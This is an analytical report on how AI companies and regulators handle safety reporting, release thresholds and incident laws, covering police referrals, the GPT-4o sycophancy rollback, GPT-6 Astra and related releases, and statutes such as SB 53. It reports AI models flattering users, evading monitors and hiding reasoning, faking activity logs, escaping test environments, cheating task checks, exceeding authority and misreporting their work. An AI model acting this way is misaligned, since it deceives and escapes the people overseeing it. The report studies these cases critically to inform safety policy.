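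California's best-known duty of this kind comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a therapist whose patient killed a woman. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of what a patient is saying during the conversation, whereas a chatbot just has the conversation. That distinction helps OpenAI with the vast number of conversations that no employee reads, but much less with this one, because staff read it and formed opinions. A duty that began only when staff read a conversation would give companies a reason to read fewer. Heavy fines for failing to report, however, could make them report everything, as in Takáts's model of banks.

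*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the families' law firm, Edelson, calls on OpenAI to disclose what it knew in June. It also highlights one reason the company gave for its caution, that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person. Most of the people who would receive such visits were never going to hurt anyone, and a police visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can go badly, so the concern is not trivial, even beside eight deaths.

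Leyton-Brown expects the tougher policy to catch more innocent users. He points to no-fly lists that barred the wrong people, and to parents whom companies reported over photographs of their children in the bath. In a similar case, which the New York Times described in 2022, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

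After that case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to companies scanning private messages for wrongdoers at all. A higher reporting threshold would reduce the number of innocent people whom police investigate, but it would not meet this objection, because companies would still have to scan conversations to apply it.

In a hypothetical example, a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content in a quarter, and 10 of those users will attack someone. With a strict test, it refers 200 users to the police, including 4 of the attackers. With a looser test, it refers 5,000, including 9 attackers. Precision falls from 2 per cent to 0.18 per cent, but the extra referrals are a better guide to the decision. Only 5 of the additional 4,800 users are attackers, or one in 960. If each referral takes an officer five hours, police spend 4,800 hours, nearly three years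 of one officer's work, for each additional attacker referred. In total, they also investigate 4,795 more people who will not attack anyone.

A bereaved parent could reasonably think these reports worthwhile, but only if the police then prevent some of the attacks, and they may not. Prevent, a British anti-terrorism programme, received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana before he murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* recounts that a public inquiry found the authorities could and should have stopped him. More referrals would probably have changed little without a better response to the first three.

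At the same inquiry in November 2026, Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, said that British authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. He is probably right, but that is an argument against reporting every breach of a platform's rules, which he said nobody had asked YouTube to do. It gives OpenAI little reason to stay near 200 referrals a quarter. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's policy lead on strategic risks, told the inquiry that experts on the company's legal team make these judgements and that the process has improved since the attack, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

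### A million reports about AI

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, runs it and passes the reports to police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or some 300 for every referral it made to law enforcement in the third quarter. Deciding whether to report is easier in these cases because a company must report an illegal image whatever the user intends, whereas reviewers who read a violent conversation have to predict what someone will do.

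OpenAI sent 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a December 2025 article. That is a 79-fold increase, but the number of images and other items in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report went from about three items to one, so much of the apparent increase came from how OpenAI grouped items into reports. The company attributed the growth to more reviewing capacity, more users and more ways to upload images. As the article notes, changes to a company's detection software or reporting criteria can also lead to more reports without any increase in abuse.

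Amazon had a far larger effect on the total. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected to train its models. Amazon removed the reported material before training but told NCMEC only that it came from outside sources. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, described Amazon's reports as "inactionable", so by her account most of the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 gave investigators nothing to pursue. She said other companies' AI-related reports had contained information she could pass to police.

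Amazon said it had deliberately set its scan to catch too much and expected many false positives. A more selective scan would have removed some of them, but the remaining reports would have been no more useful because they would still have lacked a source. If the reports had included each file's web address, NCMEC could at least have asked the host to take the file down.

Police were struggling with the CyberTipline well before these reports arrived. In 2024 Shelby Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people in government, industry and civil society and found that officers could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might look alike even though one would lead to a child being abused at home and the other would lead nowhere. Companies often left out essential details, and NCMEC had been slow to improve its software, partly because technology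 companies could pay engineers more. Some US courts also require officers to get a warrant before opening a file that nobody at the company has viewed, which added to the delay. Grossman and colleagues gathered estimates that between 5 and 8 per cent of reports led to arrests.

Some of this has improved. In May 2024 Congress required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to request it. NCMEC has also let companies bundle reports about the same viral image. Partly as a result, the number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Bundling removes duplicates, but police still cannot investigate a report that doesn't identify anyone.

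### What police need in a report

The federal statute lists the kinds of information that a company may put in a CyberTipline report but lets the company decide what to include. Four of these kinds matter most to an investigator.

| Information | What police or NCMEC can do with it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, email address, account name, internet address | Find the person | There is no suspect, as with Amazon's training data |
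| Location | Send the report to the right police force | It waits at the clearing house or goes to officers who cannot act on it |
| Time of the upload or message, with the time zone | Ask an internet provider who was using an address at that moment | Providers reassign addresses, so officers may trace the wrong household |
| Reason for the flag, and whether a person viewed the material | Judge how urgent the case is and whether they need a warrant | A widely shared joke looks the same as evidence of abuse |

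OpenAI says its CyberTipline reports may include information about the user and the child as well as the material. It also sends supplementary reports with more detail on the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse. Because these add to its total, a company trying to keep its numbers down might be tempted to skip them, even though they are among the reports police most need.

A referral about violence needs the same four kinds of information. An officer who learns only that a user "described gun violence" cannot tell a novelist from someone preparing an attack. She needs the passages that worried the reviewers, the reasons some of them had doubts, and any earlier bans. She also needs to receive the referral quickly. In February OpenAI had to ask for a contact in the Canadian police two days after the shooting. The direct line that ministers requested would let a referral go straight to Canadian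 officers, who could check it against their records of visits to the home.

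## How test results and dashboards affect releases

A decision to release a model affects everyone who will use it, unlike a police referral, which concerns one user. Companies base that decision largely on safety metrics, which staff often track together on dashboards.

A company can use a metric in two ways when deciding whether to release a model. It may decide in advance what it will do if a result crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, does this for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches a defined level of hacking skill, for instance, OpenAI must have stronger safeguards before releasing it. Alternatively, executives may weigh the metric alongside other considerations, without a fixed threshold. A threshold is harder to dismiss when a release is due, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure. Relying on judgement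 lets executives consider unexpected findings, but also lets them set aside results they dislike.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the decision to release the update, which followed four kinds of check:

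- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions about maths, coding, personality and so on, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits. They seemed to like it.
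- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some said that it felt slightly off.

OpenAI sided with the users and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

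The testers were right, as OpenAI later acknowledged. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the signals it used to train the model. This illustrates Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it becomes a worse measure. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings made the model more agreeable, and that looked like an improvement in the test.

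A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let a version's rating be its usefulness plus its flattery, and let the two vary independently between candidate versions, in bell curves with variances *u* and *v*. If a version scores *x* points above average, its expected advantage in usefulness is

*x* × *u* / (*u* + *v*).

When *u* and *v* are equal, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points more useful. If training introduces new forms of flattery, so that *v* becomes four times *u*, a version with the same score is probably only about 2 points more useful. Testing on ten times as many users would measure the rating more precisely but would not make it a better guide to usefulness.

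OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return each day. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI would therefore have found it hard to let a feeling override a result that predicted growth.

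Accounts differ on how vague that feeling was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal review. The company would then have had a fairly specific warning, but only a vague version of it would have reached the review.

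Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is somewhat sympathetic to the executives because odd behaviour is common in new models, it is often hard to say what is wrong, and relying on a qualitative judgement feels risky. A company could measure its testers' precision by recording each objection and checking it against what happened after release.

OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' opinions. It could also have delayed the update long enough to write a test for what they had noticed. Delaying a personality update by a week would have done little harm, so the testers' doubts could have justified a delay even if they weren't enough to justify withholding the update.

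After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who decides whether a doubt is serious enough to block a launch, so an executive could still overrule the testers.

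### The Critical threshold for GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI applied a fixed threshold to GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

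In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It acted before it had proof, which matters because a model that might be able to attack well-defended systems is already dangerous during testing. The table combines that announcement with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* (all 2026). Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

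| Date (2026) | Finding or reason | Paused or restricted | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Work that met the controls |
| 18 August | The same doubt, and the July intrusion | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until further notice | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
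| 28 August | New security requirements in place | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Advanced hacking features, at first open only to a group of testers | Preparation for a wider release |
| 3 September | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | The same features | Release of Astra |

Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, had limited value in the decision of 1 September because OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that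 gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

Those attacks match the wording of the threshold more closely than a benchmark score does. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to decide that a few successes were enough. That decision went against its commercial interest, which makes the finding more believable.

Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to show that its safeguards were adequate, but it did not stop the release. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards adequate less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

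Some of the figures behind that judgement are less reassuring than they look. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An average refusal rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. This holds even though real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account reviews to catch harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

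OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a hacking test instead of solving the task, as the agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. If a model makes no attempts in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. After 300 such tests, for example, the rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 200 attempts in a run of 20,000 agents.

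Within weeks, an outside test produced a different result. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, an early version of Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's test and the institute's used different situations, so both can be accurate. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and a decision-maker who saw only the company's own test would have been too confident that Astra stays within its limits in every situation.

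One safety metric got worse but did not block Astra's release. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and noted that the evidence came mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide.

That decline also makes another result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It may have behaved better, but the flags would also have halved with no change in behaviour if monitors had caught 80 per cent of misbehaviour in the old model and only 40 per cent in the new one. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also questions whether every apparent improvement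 in the model's alignment is good news. Planting known cases of misbehaviour in both models' records would help to show which explanation is right.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its own actions inaccurately.

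The model had also improved in a way users would have noticed. It was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within limits. Goodhart's law may explain why. A company that rewards an agent for finishing tasks will also reward it for getting round obstacles, unless the scoring distinguishes obstacles the agent should overcome from limits it should respect. OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release.

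Here, unlike in April 2025, poor results on behaviour outweighed good results on usefulness. The 2025 promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch may have helped, but other factors may have too. Tests had shown the behaviour, so Jain's team did not have to rely on a feeling. The Hugging Face intrusion had made an agent that exceeds its authority look much more dangerous. Cancelling also did OpenAI relatively little harm, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

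OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to list its shares, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra had not clearly fixed the honesty problem in its predecessor, GPT-6.1. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a safety document in which OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had described GPT-6.1's results only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on them. GPT-6.2 may have been far better than GPT-6.1, which was cancelled, but still slightly worse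 than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

The same document records more signs that the model recognises when someone is testing it. The AI newsletter writer thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. This is a good reason to give an unchanged score less weight than before, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 is less safe.

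GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at its framework's High level for AI self-improvement. As with the hacking threshold, the company responded by adding safeguards, in this case more monitoring and alignment checks, and still released the model.

### One model, three time horizons

A threshold also needs a measurement that people can agree on, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how hard that can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task's automatic check without doing the work as intended.

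The estimate is lowest if cheating attempts count as failures, higher if they are left out, and highest if they count as successes. An invented example shows why the gap is so wide. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate *p* is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (40 out of 70) if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

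METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For a single task length *t*, such a curve gives a horizon of

*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*),

where *β* measures how steeply success falls with length. If *β* is 0.5, the three success rates give horizons of about 7, 28 and 87 hours. When the curve is this shallow, a moderate disagreement about scoring becomes a twelvefold disagreement about the horizon.

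METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, and each rule for counting cheating attempts has a weakness. Counting them all as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work that an employer would not accept. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, although it may cheat mostly on the ones it finds hardest. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours can't be taken literally.

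If a company had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under two of the scoring rules but not the third. The company would have to set both the scoring rule and the threshold before it saw the results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever rule allowed the release. The rate of cheating may matter more than the horizon for a safety decision, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test.

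### Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic tied its development to thresholds and promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies instead on safety roadmaps, which set out its plans, and on reports that assess the risk from its models.

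Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. It also said that tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, published four months later, support the second point.

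Critics replied that a promise with this exception will lapse in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings in much the same way. The new policy also leaves Anthropic to judge how large its own lead is.

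Competition is a reasonable argument against a long pause, since a company that stopped for two years might have no influence left, but it is a much weaker argument against a short one. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic, and released Astra soon afterwards. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 and released a new model within two months. Those cases don't show how an open-ended pause would affect a company, but they suggest that a leading developer can wait for weeks while it repairs a safeguard and still compete. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a few weeks and dropped only the promise of an open-ended pause.

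Uncertain test results are also a poor reason to abandon thresholds, because a company can write a rule that applies while the evidence is unclear. OpenAI, for example, acted on 7 August because it could not rule out the Critical level. Such a rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, and a company that can't accept those delays should say so when writing it.

### Many metrics or one decisive result

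Interconnects puts the number of signals that OpenAI checked before the GPT-4o release in the hundreds. That sounds thorough, but similar tests tend to make similar mistakes. If *n* metrics measure the same quality equally well and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent metrics. With a correlation of 0.3, ten metrics are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Even that overstates their value when they all leave out the same problem. A single test for sycophancy would probably have helped OpenAI more than another hundred tests of maths and coding.

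If any one of 100 independent tests can block a release, and each wrongly fails a safe model 1 per cent of the time, a safe model will be blocked 63 per cent of the time. Managers who see most releases fail will soon get used to overruling the tests, as doctors do with drug alerts. A company therefore has reason to let only a few tests block a release and to have people investigate failures on the rest.

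In 2026, a few test results seem to have mattered most. Working attacks on well-defended software determined Astra's Critical status, and failures of scope and honesty stopped GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI has not published its internal discussions, so other results may have mattered too. OpenAI had to test widely to find the decisive results, because nobody knew beforehand that GPT-6.1 would misreport its work. Broad testing is therefore useful even if most of the scores never change a decision.

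The broadest halt of the year came in September, when OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a single event. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took far longer than OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

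## What the law makes reportable and what has moved regulators

OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to make those release decisions, and it had little legal reason to tell regulators about the events behind them. The EU and California require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York soon will too, but nearly all of these duties apply only after someone has suffered serious harm. Officials learned of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 mainly from victims, journalists and the companies' public statements.

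### The main reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds more precise deadlines. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents and to submit regular summaries of risk. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but gives companies less time to report. The California rows below follow the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

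| Duty | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulator | None required | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
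| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | The same harms; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | None required | August 2025 |
| SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, any suitable authority | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 | January 2026 |
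| SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | None | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | January 2027 |

The EU planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026 but postponed them. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes it as similar to California's law, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

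Sending internal-use summaries is the only duty in the table that does not depend on an incident. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a plan for managing the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. In principle, officials could have learned from such a summary before July that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their tests. But the developer writes the assessment and chooses what goes into the summary. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI told the state.

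### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
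4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The first three triggers therefore all require harm. OpenAI would have to report the theft of its most capable model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

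Several published summaries make the law sound broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) and Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (2025) both gave cyberattacks as an example of a reportable incident. The statute mentions cyberattacks only as one way a model might cause a catastrophe of that size. A law firm's alert in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), says in one place that companies must report "any safety incidents".

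Some of the confusion comes from the law itself, which has a separate chapter on whistleblowers with its own definition. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, quotes a version, apparently from that chapter, that also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage. Gomez and colleagues cite the whistleblower chapter when they discuss the reporting duty, so they describe the trigger for reporting as slightly wider than it is.

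### Why the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been reportable

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. It clearly failed the first three tests, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth test is less clear. On 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, METR published its independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The exception for tests may not apply either, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive its monitors. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute does not specify how to measure that.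 The office has since defended its reading by saying that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't settle whether this deception was reportable.

EU law may not have covered the main model in the intrusion. Constantin points out that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and this one was an internal prototype. But CBS News reports that OpenAI was testing two models and that only one was unreleased. If the other was already on the market in Europe, OpenAI may have had a duty to report that model's part in the attack.

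The second obstacle is that a regulator would have to decide whether the agents did serious harm to property when they copied private code and used stolen credentials. The Code is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. But it is only a way of complying with Article 55, so it can't extend the duty to a model that the article does not cover.

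### A stress test of the rules

For their exercise with ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some exclude military uses?
3. Is it a type that officials should hear about at once, such as help with a biological weapon, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control?
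4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that other systems may share?

They escalated five of the ten incidents to the international level, judged that two deserved an alert and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was OpenAI's failure to tell police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Her conversations might have given police a warning, but the framework's first question excludes any case in which AI did not help to cause the harm. A rule written for AI failures would therefore not require the kind of referral that Canadian ministers want.

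The exercise exposed four gaps in existing laws. Three affect the reporting of single events and clusters of events, and the fourth concerns continuing harms that have no single event to report. The first gap is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI event the same way when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the hazard and its result. Under their third question, the Hugging Face intrusion would have been escalated as a loss of control, whatever the damage.

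Second, the laws judge events one at a time. The paper's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people used to make sexualised images of others without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5.

That conclusion relies partly on the assessors' judgement. The rules require a severity of at least 4, but Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok case did not reach 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. They escalated it after considering the images as a group. Most readers would agree, but another team using the same scale might not have escalated it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors could disagree and that ten cases can't represent every type of risk.

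Third, developers can't test whether they have crossed some of the thresholds. To decide whether a chatbot has breached the EU's fundamental-rights law, a company would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both.

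### How EU banks add up related incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial companies, deals with the second and third gaps. Its thresholds are figures a bank can check, including more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. A bank must also look for repeated incidents and judge them together if at least two happen within six months and appear to have the same root cause.

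Suppose a faulty software update stops a bank's payments three times in four months. Each failure affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000, so none crosses either threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which crosses both, so the bank has to report them as one major incident.

An AI regulator could apply the same rule to agents that repeatedly escape from tests through the same weakness. But aggregation would not have brought OpenAI's escapes under SB 53, because California measures harm in deaths, injuries and property damage, and combining escapes that injure nobody does not change the number of injuries. Legislators would also need a threshold based on something a developer can count, such as the number of outside systems its agents entered without permission.

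### Crash reports from automated cars

California has not said how many AI incident reports it has received. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives no total, and the first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The EU's AI Office is not known to have published a count either.

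Automated cars have a longer record. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash involving driver assistance must also meet a condition such as a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or, until 2025, a vehicle that needed towing. Companies do not have to decide whether the software caused the crash, which is the first question in Gomez and colleagues' test.

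NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving. By December 2024 NHTSA had data on more than 2,700 crashes, and it told Reuters that these had influenced ten investigations and nine recalls. That is about one investigation for every 270 crashes, close to the rate at which NASA's analysts turn pilots' reports into alerts. The figures don't show how many of the investigations would have happened without the order.

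In October 2024 NHTSA drew directly on the reports when it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas. It had found four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A regulator that received all four reports was much better placed to see the pattern than local police, who could have taken each crash for an ordinary accident.

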